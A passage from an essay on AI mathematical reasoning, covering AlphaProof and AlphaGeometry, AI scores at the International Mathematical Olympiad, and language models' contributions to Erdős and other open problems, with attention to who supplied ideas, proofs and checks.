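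Q + c · P · √N / (k + 1).

Q is higher when the proof seems to need fewer steps after that tactic. P reflects the probability the network assigned to the tactic. N counts the visits to all tactics from this state, k counts the visits to this one, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is large for a tactic with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as the search revisits that tactic. The search therefore mostly follows the most promising lines but still tries the others.

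Some tactics split a goal. Once the proof supplies p as the required prime, AlphaProof still has to prove that p is prime and that p is larger than n. It gives priority to the goal it estimates to be harder. If one goal needs two more steps and the other five, it counts the remaining distance as five. Hubert and colleagues could have used the total, seven, but counting only the longest branch encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

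The network plays no part in judging whether a proof is correct. When no goals remain, Lean rechecks the whole proof from the beginning, and a further test confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, but Lean rejects it here, so it only wastes time.

### Training on 80 million statements

The network learned first from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of computer code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 human-written proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's public library of formal mathematics. Each example paired a proof state with the tactic a person had used there, so after this training the network could imitate people who write Lean proofs.

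To improve further, AlphaProof had to learn from its own attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. AlphaZero could do this by playing chess against itself, because every game starts from the same position. Mathematics has no single starting position, so AlphaProof needed a huge supply of different statements to prove, but people had written only a small number in Lean.

The researchers used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It made many different translations of each problem, producing about 80 million formal statements. The translations were often wrong. In a test on 50 representative Olympiad problems before the 2024 competition, the model translated 60 per cent correctly at the first attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. These errors did little harm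 to training. If a translation leaves out the word "positive", for example, the resulting statement may be false, but AlphaProof can still practise by disproving it.

For each attempt, a scheduling program picked a statement and chose at random whether AlphaProof would try to prove or disprove it. The program favoured statements that AlphaProof had solved on some attempts but not others, and allowed more searching after a failure. The system discarded failed attempts and trained the network on the successful proofs and disproofs, with one example in ten still coming from Mathlib.

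This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. Translating the problems had taken more, about 100,000 TPU-days over the whole project. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search per problem. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more searching.

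### Learning from variants of a hard problem

When ordinary searching fails, AlphaProof can go on training while it works on a single problem. The first problem of the 2024 Olympiad is a good example of what it has to deal with. Write ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down to a whole number. The problem asks for which real numbers α the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n. The answer is the even whole numbers, including zero and the negative ones. An easier variant might assume from the start that α is a whole number.

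Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, including special cases, generalisations, analogous problems and possible intermediate results. Another program systematically alters the problem's assumptions and goals. Promising variants serve as examples for generating more, and as many as 15 rounds of this produce hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem. Hubert and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician George Pólya, who advised students stuck on a problem to try a related, easier one first.

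They measured the effect on two sets of problems they had kept out of training. One has 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and the other has 189 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
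| 50 TPU-days of learning from variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of learning from variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Learning from variants added roughly 15 percentage points on each set over 12 hours of search, but it used a thousand times as much computing, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of learning. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, had already added about 11 points. At that rate, another thousand-fold increase would have added 12 to 14 points. That estimate is probably too high, since returns tend to diminish, but it suggests that the extra computing alone could explain a good part of the gain.

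With the full 500 TPU-days, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

### AlphaGeometry's division of labour

AlphaProof did not attempt Olympiad geometry, because in 2024 Mathlib lacked many of the definitions needed even to state the problems. Google DeepMind had a separate system for them. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version, AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a deduction engine.

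The deduction engine applies fixed rules of geometry to a figure until it can derive nothing more. It is fast and thorough, but it works only with the points it has, and many proofs need an extra one. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The usual proof adds D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. In AlphaGeometry, the language model proposes points like D. The engine adds the point to the figure and resumes deducing, and the two take turns until they reach the conclusion or run out of time.

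Few human proofs of this kind exist in a form a computer can use, so the researchers made their own training data. They generated random figures, had the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the points it depended on. Each proof that needed a point not mentioned in the theorem gave the language model an example of a useful extra point. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from recent Olympiads.

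Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84 per cent of the geometry problems set at the Olympiads from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54 per cent for the first version. It runs several searches at once and shares results between them. The researchers also extended the language the system uses to represent problems, so that it covers 88 per cent of the Olympiad geometry problems instead of 66. AlphaGeometry 2 therefore solved about 95 per cent of the problems it could represent.

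Most of this success seems to come from the deduction engine rather than the language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports a test on the same 30 problems with no language model. Adding points at random solved 25, as many as the first AlphaGeometry had, and adding them by hand-written rules solved 28.

The same paper raises the possibility that programming mistakes led AlphaGeometry to some erroneous proofs. Its researchers therefore had an IMO gold medallist check their system's proofs by hand. AlphaGeometry does not write its proofs in Lean, so anyone who accepts one without reading it is relying on the engine to be correct.

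### The 2024 Olympiad

An Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points. For the 2024 competition, the researchers stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges did not object, because they wanted to know whether the system could solve the problems, and contestants also get them in their own languages. One of the two combinatorics problems was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts had not managed it after a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly handled the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

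All three problems required an answer as well as a proof. The researchers had Gemini generate 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. One natural guess for the first problem, "all whole numbers", fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give a sum of 3, which is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong candidates for that problem, each within ten minutes. On the sixth problem it eliminated only 7 per cent, which left many more candidates for the full proof attempts.

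AlphaProof then spent two to three days on each problem, learning from variants of it. It solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither combinatorics problem. One of the algebra problems was the hardest in the competition, and only five of the 609 students had solved it.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the key step, which was to add a point E on a line through B so that angle AEB is a right angle. This created many pairs of similar triangles. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist and one of the two judges, called it very impressive that a program could find such a non-obvious construction, and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

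The two systems scored 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver range and one point short of gold. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, and only the geometry solution would have been ready within that time. The time the systems took matters for a comparison with students but not for the 1957 forecast, which sets no time limit for a machine's proof.

Besides translating the problems, people decided which system should attempt each one and wrote the worked examples that showed Gemini how to guess answers. While developing AlphaProof, they had also given it about 100 elementary theorems that Mathlib lacked, along with some definitions and tactics. But nobody supplied a step of the proofs or a hint about these problems, whereas EQP had built on Winker's preparatory work.

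### Gold medals in ordinary prose

AlphaProof's approach did not lead for long. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-level score from a language model that read the problems in ordinary English and wrote its proofs in prose. The Chinese company ByteDance entered a system that works in Lean, as AlphaProof does.

| System | Form of the proofs | Score out of 42 | Time | Graders |
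|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Lean, with geometry separate | 28 | Up to three days | Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | Prose | 35 | 4.5 hours per session | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model (2025) | Prose | 35 | 4.5 hours per session | Three former IMO medallists, for OpenAI |
| ByteDance's Seed Prover (2025) | Lean, with geometry separate | 30 | Three days | IMO, which certified the score |

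Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. ByteDance's research group, ByteDance Seed (2025), reports that Seed Prover solved four in the time allowed and earned two points for part of another. It completed that proof after four more days, which would have raised its score to 35 points, matching the other two models. The Express Tribune reports that 67 of the 630 students won gold.

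Marking a prose proof takes judgement. vEnhance (2025), a coordinator at both Olympiads, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organisers agree on a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, including the credit for common kinds of partial progress. Coordinators then settle each student's score with the leaders of the student's team. Another coordinator writes in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark, but when a proof is messy or unusual, coordinators have to work out whether it is valid and how serious any gap is. The same coordinator found OpenAI's proofs oddly written and asked to see the prompts, because even a few extra words in a prompt could make a problem much easier.

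Google's result had the stronger certification. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing was used or whether people were involved.

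Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, disclosed that Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on approaching Olympiad questions. This help seems to have made little difference. The Decoder reports that, according to the Google DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh, a version without it reached the same score.

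Released models could also reach a gold-level score. The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's standard model, earned only 31.5 per cent on the 2025 problems by itself. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang put the same model into a loop in which it wrote a solution, looked for errors and revised. The loop produced correct solutions to five of the six problems, and did equally well with models from OpenAI and xAI.

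A year later, at the Shanghai Olympiad in July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, or RedNote, scored a perfect 42 out of 42. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, notes that the model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of a family of three. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia in the same week. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said its rules for the test barred human intervention and that the IMO's organisers received its solutions for grading. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. The investor Deedy Das then tried the problems on four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI,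 and reported 42 points for each.

### What Lean can and cannot guarantee

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Hubert and colleagues had to correct a widely used set of formal competition problems because some of its statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a program can give a valid proof of such a statement without solving the original problem. Someone still has to read the statement, though that is much less work than reading the proof.

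The formal proofs are often too long to read. Seed Prover's solution to the fourth problem of 2025 runs to 4,000 lines, and a participant in a Lean community (2025) forum discussion noted that the proof of the first problem by Harmonic, another AI company, was 96,000 characters long. Lean needs every routine step that a human reader would fill in without noticing, and these systems do not seem to search much for short proofs. A reader learns little more from a formal proof of this length than that the theorem is true, while a prose proof can also show why it is true.

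Prose may be preferable at an Olympiad, where the graders know a solution to every problem, they have a marking scheme, and the proofs are a few pages long. With an open problem, the graders have no solution to compare against, and a subtle gap in a long argument can escape several expert readers, so a formal proof is worth the trouble of translating the question into a formal language.

AlphaProof meets the forecast's condition "proved", even on the strict reading. The prose proofs of 2025 meet it too, since mathematicians checked them and found them complete, although their correctness rests on the graders' judgement. EQP had met the condition, or nearly met it, in 1996, but it could work only on problems stated in a narrow logical language. AlphaProof can attempt any problem that can be stated in Lean using the definitions in Lean's library, which already covered much of undergraduate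 mathematics.

### Known answers

The Olympiad theorems do not meet the condition "new", because the organisers have solutions before any contestant sees the problems. Myers, who judged AlphaProof's proofs with Gowers, had chaired the committee that selected the problems. The proofs may be new, however. ByteDance says that Seed Prover's solution to the fifth problem of 2025 differs from every published human solution, which would be enough to meet the condition on the lenient reading.

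Even a perfect Olympiad score, which takes six correct proofs, would not require proving a theorem that is important in any sense. Committees choose the problems because they are hard, surprising and solvable with school mathematics, and mathematicians have no other reason to care about them. For example, nothing else in mathematics depends on which values of α make a sum of rounded numbers divisible by n, and specialists do not study the question.

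One can reply that the scores mattered as a sign that research results would follow, not because anyone wanted the theorems themselves. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician who worked on Google's Olympiad systems, said in July 2025 that the same approach could apply to research problems, including ones in physics.

Several people doubted at the time that success on Olympiad problems would carry over to research. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who pointed out that students spend an average of an hour and a half on each Olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought research would demand long-term planning and consistency, and that it offers less training data and no clear measure of success. He answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics,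 was clearly on the horizon. Hubert and colleagues had the related reservation about AlphaProof that Olympiad problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while mathematicians at the frontier often have to invent new ones.

The research group Epoch AI made a narrower objection in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). It argued that the five problems the gold-level models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The exam happened to have almost no problems of intermediate difficulty, which could have shown progress. This seems right about 2025, and it is a good reason not to read much into the step from silver to gold. The 2024 result was more informative, since AlphaProof solved a problem that only five students had solved.

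The broader doubts have not held up as well. In December 2025, Axiom Math entered its Lean-based system, AxiomProver, in the Putnam competition. Axiom (2026) reports that the system proved all twelve problems, eight of them within the exam time. Five months later, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that five leading journals had accepted AxiomProver's proofs, with accompanying articles by human mathematicians. Ken Ono, the company's founding mathematician, said the system had in some cases produced a complete formal proof of an open problem in about a day. Google DeepMind also applied its method to open problems, with AlphaProof Nexus.

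The Olympiad results were a sign that harder results would come, but Litt was right that a gold-level score didn't indicate how soon. In 1957 Simon had similarly relied on the Logic Theorist's proofs of old theorems to predict a date, and he was wrong by decades.

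## A discovery by the machine: language models on open problems

The Olympiad problems all had known answers. In 2025 mathematicians began giving language models questions that, as far as they knew, nobody had answered. Accounts of the successes differ in how much credit they give the machine. To compare them, it helps to ask who chose the problem, who had the decisive idea, who wrote the proof and who checked it.

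Under the lenient reading of "discovered", the machine has to supply only the decisive idea, while under the strict reading it also has to supply the theorem's statement. Writing and checking the proof are more relevant to the condition "proved", but they matter here too, because a model often surrounds a good idea with errors and whoever removes them has done part of the work.

Many of the cases come from a collection of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. He posed more than a thousand, some with cash prizes, across about 1,500 papers and many letters. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom started to gather them on a website, where each problem has a number, a discussion page and a status such as "open" or "solved". At the end of October 2025 the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

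### Ten solutions that already existed

Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University gave a screenshot of problem 339 to GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's general-purpose language model. The problem comes from a 100-page paper of 1980 that about 700 later works cite. GPT-5 Pro found a published solution in one of those works at the first attempt. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then had GPT-5 search the literature for every problem listed as "open" on the site. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 found full solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten more.

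In October 2025 Sellke announced the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers that he personally did not know about. Weil deleted the post.

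"Found a solution" can mean solving a problem or finding where somebody else solved it. Erdős posed these ten problems, and earlier mathematicians had the ideas and wrote the proofs, so the machine discovered nothing in the forecast's sense. The status "open" had also misled people. Sawhney and Sellke explain that it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and did not find one.

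The backlash went too far in the other direction. GPT-5 had searched the literature skillfully, but Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had merely scraped answers off the internet. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and it proves a more general result in different vocabulary. The answer to problem 1043 is in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For problem 750, GPT-5 added its own short deduction connecting an existing theorem to a partial answer. Mathematicians had wasted effort for lack of such searches. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on a problem already solved in 1976.

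A model can also make the opposite mistake and present an old proof as its own. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof of a lower bound. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they started over and asked GPT-5 Pro the same question, it named Alon's paper.

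FunSearch's cap set raised no such doubts, because everyone in the field knew the record was 496. Most Erdős problems have no such record, so Bloom and Terence Tao began posting failed literature searches on the site as weak evidence that a problem was open.

### A proof in dialogue

In the same month, Ernest Ryu and Uijeong Jang of the University of California, Los Angeles, used GPT-5 Pro to settle an open question about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a widely used procedure from 1983 for finding the lowest point of a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. If the bottom of the bowl is flat, the function has many lowest points. Mathematicians knew that the method brings the function's value down to the minimum, but not whether it always converges to a single point or might keep moving around the flat bottom forever. Jang and Ryu (2025) prove in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated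 Gradient Method* that it converges to a single point.

They first replaced the method's separate steps with continuous motion, like that of a ball rolling in the bowl with friction that fades over time. If X(t) is the ball's position, f the function and m its minimum value, each lowest point z has an energy

E(z) = t²(f(X) − m) + ½‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖².

Earlier researchers had shown that this energy never increases, so it settles down to a limit. Suppose now that the ball keeps returning close to two different lowest points, z₁ and z₂. The decisive idea is to subtract one energy from the other. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

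E(z₁) − E(z₂) = tD′ + 2D,

where D is the squared distance from the ball to z₁ minus the squared distance to z₂. The left side settles down, and this forces D to settle down too. But D is negative whenever the ball is close to z₁ and positive whenever it is close to z₂, so it cannot settle. The ball therefore approaches only one point.

Jang and Ryu chose the problem and its continuous version. GPT-5 Pro generated arguments, about 80 per cent of them wrong. The researchers discarded the bad ones, picked out promising ideas and asked the model to develop them, and it eventually produced the final argument. Going from the continuous version back to the original method was fairly easy, and they think they could have done it themselves in a day or two. Later models failed when the researchers gave them the original problem without the continuous version.

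Jang and Ryu call the proof simple in hindsight, but Ryu and several other specialists had tried the problem earlier and missed the subtraction. Most previous work had used a method that succeeds when the friction is stronger but fails in this case.

After the announcement, James R. Lee wrote a single prompt that could get GPT-5 Pro to produce the whole continuous proof, though Jang and Ryu needed three tries. The prompt included a suggestion to look at pairs of points that the ball might approach. This is a substantial hint because the decisive step compares two such points.

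Checking the model's work was the weak point. An early version of the paper also claimed partial results for weaker friction, which Jang and Ryu later withdrew because the model's argument contained a fatal error they had missed. The one-prompt proof that they print as correct also seems to have a gap. It uses a different energy, subtracts a running total from it, and assumes without proof that this total stays finite. From this it derives an estimate that, elsewhere in the paper, Jang and Ryu say may be false and cannot be established with existing techniques. The gap does not affect their main proof, and it can be repaired because the subtraction also works with the older energy.

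### One idea from GPT-5

Sawhney and Sellke's work contained one new solution to an Erdős problem, Problem 848. The problem is to find the largest set of whole numbers up to N such that, for any members a and b, including when they are equal, ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, which leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25, form such a set because ab + 1 is always divisible by 25. They make up 4 per cent of all whole numbers. Erdős asked for a proof that no such set is larger once N is large.

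On Bloom's site, Wouter van Doorn had considered the case where a and b are equal. Then a² + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime. Only about 10.5 per cent of numbers a meet this condition, so no valid set can contain a larger share of the numbers. Stijn Cambie suggested in a comment how to improve this bound, and Sawhney based a prompt on that suggestion.

GPT-5 Pro proposed looking at a single unexpected member b, one whose remainder on division by 25 is neither 7 nor 18 (18 works as well as 7). For any other member a, both a² + 1 and ab + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime, but 25 cannot divide both. This restriction lowers the limit from 10.5 to about 5.5 per cent. If b is even, then ab + 1 is odd and 4 cannot divide it either, so the limit falls to 3.8 per cent. Because this is below 4 per cent, a set of the largest size contains no unexpected even number. Similar arguments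 rule out the odd ones.

GPT-5 Pro made many errors when it tried to finish the proof, and Sawhney and Sellke completed it themselves. They describe the result as a key step from GPT-5 "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". They also note that models often miss obvious examples that rule out an approach, perhaps because mathematicians rarely publish why they abandoned one.

### A formal proof of a 1947 result

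GPT-5 had almost the opposite role in problem 707, for which Erdős had offered $1,000. A Sidon set is a set of numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. A perfect difference set modulo v is one in which every non-zero remainder occurs exactly once as a difference. For example, 1, 2 and 4 form a perfect difference set modulo 7 because their differences give each of the remainders 1 to 6 once. In at least 16 papers from 1976 on, Erdős conjectured that, whatever finite Sidon set one starts with, adding more numbers to it can produce a perfect difference set for some v.

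In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) disprove this with the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. They show that any perfect difference set containing 1, 2, 4 and 8 must also contain 16. It then cannot contain 13, because 16 − 13 and 4 − 1 are the same difference.

They found the counterexample by generating many perfect difference sets on a computer and checking which Sidon sets never appeared in them. Language models were little help in proving that it worked. Then, while looking for something else, they came across a 1947 paper in which Marshall Hall gave a different counterexample in a single sentence, 29 years before Erdős first posed the problem. Their argument that 16 must belong to the set follows Hall's proof. No language model they tried could find Hall's result, even when told that it existed. They suspect that a paywall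 kept most of the paper out of the training data.

They were puzzled that nobody had noticed, so they decided to have Lean check both counterexamples. They were not Lean experts, so they explained the argument to ChatGPT, running GPT-5, which wrote more than 6,000 lines of Lean in about a week. It defined one of the cleverer pairings in the proof without a hint, but then took days and 250 lines to prove that a finite set made up of pairs has an even number of members. People still had to read the Lean statement to check that it matched the conjecture. An existing Lean version had accidentally allowed v = 0, which makes the conjecture true.

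Other versions of the paper list ChatGPT and Lean as authors, much as Newell, Shaw and Simon had listed the Logic Theorist. But the theorem was not new, and the decisive idea did not come from the machine. A formal proof does not guarantee that a theorem is new or that a machine came up with the idea behind it.

### Two results with less human steering

The strongest 2025 evidence of discovery by a language model comes from two less famous problems, which Sébastien Bubeck, Sellke and Steven Yin gave to GPT-5 inside a program designed to support mathematical research. One of them is about trees, which are connected networks without loops. Any five connected points in a tree form a path, a star with four arms, or a Y shape in which one of the three arms is two links long. If P, S and Y are the numbers of each in a tree, the theorem is that

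29Y ≤ 42P + 144S + 504.

In 2013, Bubeck and Nati Linial conjectured this inequality with an unspecified constant in place of 504, along with an infinite family of similar inequalities. A later paper proved the first in the family and refuted every one from the third on, leaving this one, the second, undecided. The researchers asked GPT-5, which had no web access, to prove the first, then gave it that proof and asked it to prove or disprove the second. They rejected a few incorrect proofs, checked the final one and edited it for clarity, but they report that the mathematics is entirely GPT-5's. Its proof of the first inequality takes a page and a half, compared with four pages of calculation in the earlier human proof.

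Few mathematicians are likely to have tried the problem, since the later paper had only three citations in ten years. But Bubeck had considered it the most interesting open problem in the 2013 paper, and GPT-5 supplied both the idea and the proof.

The second problem dates from a 2012 conference on learning theory. A network grows one point at a time, and each point has a hidden attractiveness of either 1 or w. A new point is more likely to attach to an existing point whose neighbours are attractive. Can someone who sees only the shape of the finished network work out w? GPT-5's answer was to count the points that have just one link. As the network grows, their share of all points approaches

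3(w + 1)² / (2(w + 2)(2w + 1)),

which rises steadily from 2/3 when w is 1 towards 3/4 as w increases, so the share reveals w. Nobody had suggested looking at this quantity to GPT-5, and in a closely related model it reveals nothing. The outline of the proof was GPT-5's, but people supplied some of the details. The 2012 question also asked how large the network has to be for a good estimate, which this proof does not settle.

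In the same paper, Timothy Gowers reported that he had found GPT-5 useful for references and small subproblems, but he thought models were not yet "likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem", meaning one for which the field's standard tricks are not enough. The tree result is compatible with this view because a model supplied the main idea, but the problem's difficulty is unknown.

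### The first Erdős problems solved by AI alone

By Christmas 2025, no AI had publicly taken an Erdős problem from question to new solution without mathematical help from humans. The supporting program that succeeded on trees had failed on the few Erdős problems the researchers tried first. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

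Barreto and his friend Liam Price succeeded days later with problem 728, a question about divisibility. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they wrote a prompt that made the problem seem easier than it was. The first solution answered one version of the question, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. GPT-5.2 Pro then extended the argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle turned it into a formal proof on 6 January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls the result the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature.

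Google DeepMind may have been slightly earlier. In 1980 Erdős and Ronald Graham had asked, in problem 1051, about the sum

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

for a sequence of whole numbers that grows extremely fast. They wanted to know whether it must be irrational. Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, proved the main case. *LeanMarathon* (2026) counts this among four Erdős problems that Google DeepMind reported solving autonomously in December 2025, although the team's paper on them did not appear until January. The LeanMarathon system has since turned the full solution of problem 1051 into 8,513 lines of Lean.

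*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Erdős problem 728 as open but minor, and says it was solved with known methods. It also notes that problem 397, another Erdős problem that GPT-5.2 Pro solved that month, had appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad team.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who had the decisive idea | Who wrote the proof | Who checked it |
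|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems (October 2025) | Erdős | Earlier mathematicians | Earlier mathematicians | People |
| Nesterov's method (October 2025) | People | GPT-5 Pro, in dialogue | Mostly GPT-5 Pro | People |
| Problem 707 (October 2025) | Erdős | People, and Hall in 1947 | People in prose, GPT-5 in Lean | Lean, with people reading the statement |
| Problem 848 (November 2025) | Erdős | GPT-5 Pro, building on people's comments | People | People |
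| Tree inequality (November 2025) | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5, with light editing | People |
| Growing network (November 2025) | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5, with some details from people | People |
| Problem 728 (January 2026) | Erdős | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro in prose, Aristotle in Lean | Lean |

### How many problems the systems failed on

A list of successes leaves out the failures, which few people publish. Two Google DeepMind campaigns are more informative because the company reported how many problems it tried.

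| Campaign | Problems tried | New solutions | Existing solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia (January 2026) | 700 Erdős problems | 4 (0.6%) | 9 |
| AlphaProof Nexus (May 2026) | 353 Erdős problems | 9 (2.5%) | Not part of the task |
| AlphaProof Nexus (May 2026) | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | 44 (8.9%) | Not part of the task |

In Aletheia's campaign, more than two-thirds of the successes were solutions that already existed. The same confusion of existing solutions with new ones had embarrassed OpenAI in October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also counts four new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading the total of 13 in 700 as a success rate, because the total mixes new proofs with old ones and nobody had independently established that all 700 problems were open.

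AlphaProof Nexus combines a language model with Lean. The model writes a formal proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model revises. This cycle can run for hours or days without human help. The system could attempt only the 353 Erdős problems that people had already stated in Lean. According to Aarhus University, two of the nine it solved dated from 1970. The 44 conjectures came from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number patterns. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the system also settled a 15-year-old question in algebraic geometry and improved a bound in convex optimization.

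Google DeepMind put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but that figure leaves out most of the cost of running the system on the other 344 Erdős problems to find out which ones it could solve. *Eureka* (2026) notes that a basic loop of a language model and Lean, without the more elaborate machinery, also solved all nine problems, though at greater cost on the hardest ones.

*Eureka* describes a service that proves 670 of 672 problems from past Putnam competitions, using an openly available Chinese model with no special training in Lean. AlphaProof Nexus, a specialised system from a leading company, solved only about one in forty of the open Erdős problems it tried. Litt's distinction between competition problems and research therefore still had some force, at least in the spring of 2026.

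Better models soon led to more significant results. In May 2026 a paper by Barreto, Price, Tao and others resolved problem 1196, which concerns sets in which no number divides another. In the same month an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a far more important result.

### Why Erdős problems suited the machines

Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory. Their statements are usually short, and understanding them rarely requires mastering a large theory. Language models have done best in these fields. Bloom told Physics World that, to the best of his knowledge, AI had not done anything interesting in category theory, a much more abstract field.

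The problems also vary widely in difficulty. Leading mathematicians have failed for decades to solve some of them, while others appeared once in an obscure paper and may never have been seriously attempted. A system that can solve only the easiest one per cent will still solve several. Bloom hoped from the start that newer techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones.

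Bloom's website gave AI companies a single list of problems to work through, and its volunteers could spot an old solution or a misreading within hours. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project supplied Lean statements for some of the problems. But the volunteers cannot keep up with everything. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the models' solutions, and he relies on Barreto to find people who do. Bloom complains of AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

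This selection makes the evidence lopsided. Success on Erdős problems is weak evidence of how AI would do in fields where the hard part is building a theory or finding the right definition. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of claims to have solved open problems with AI, does not treat its own list as a definitive count because it found so much overlap with Bloom's collection. A rising number of solved problems is also a poor measure of progress, because solvers tend to clear the easy ones first. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark meant to make the comparisons more rigorous, and gives the site's current total as 1,217 problems, with 652 unsolved.

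The low success rates do not count against the 1957 forecast, which requires only one theorem. But when a system solves only a few problems in hundreds, those few are likely to be among the easiest, and an easy theorem is less likely to be important.

### "Discover" at the end of 2025

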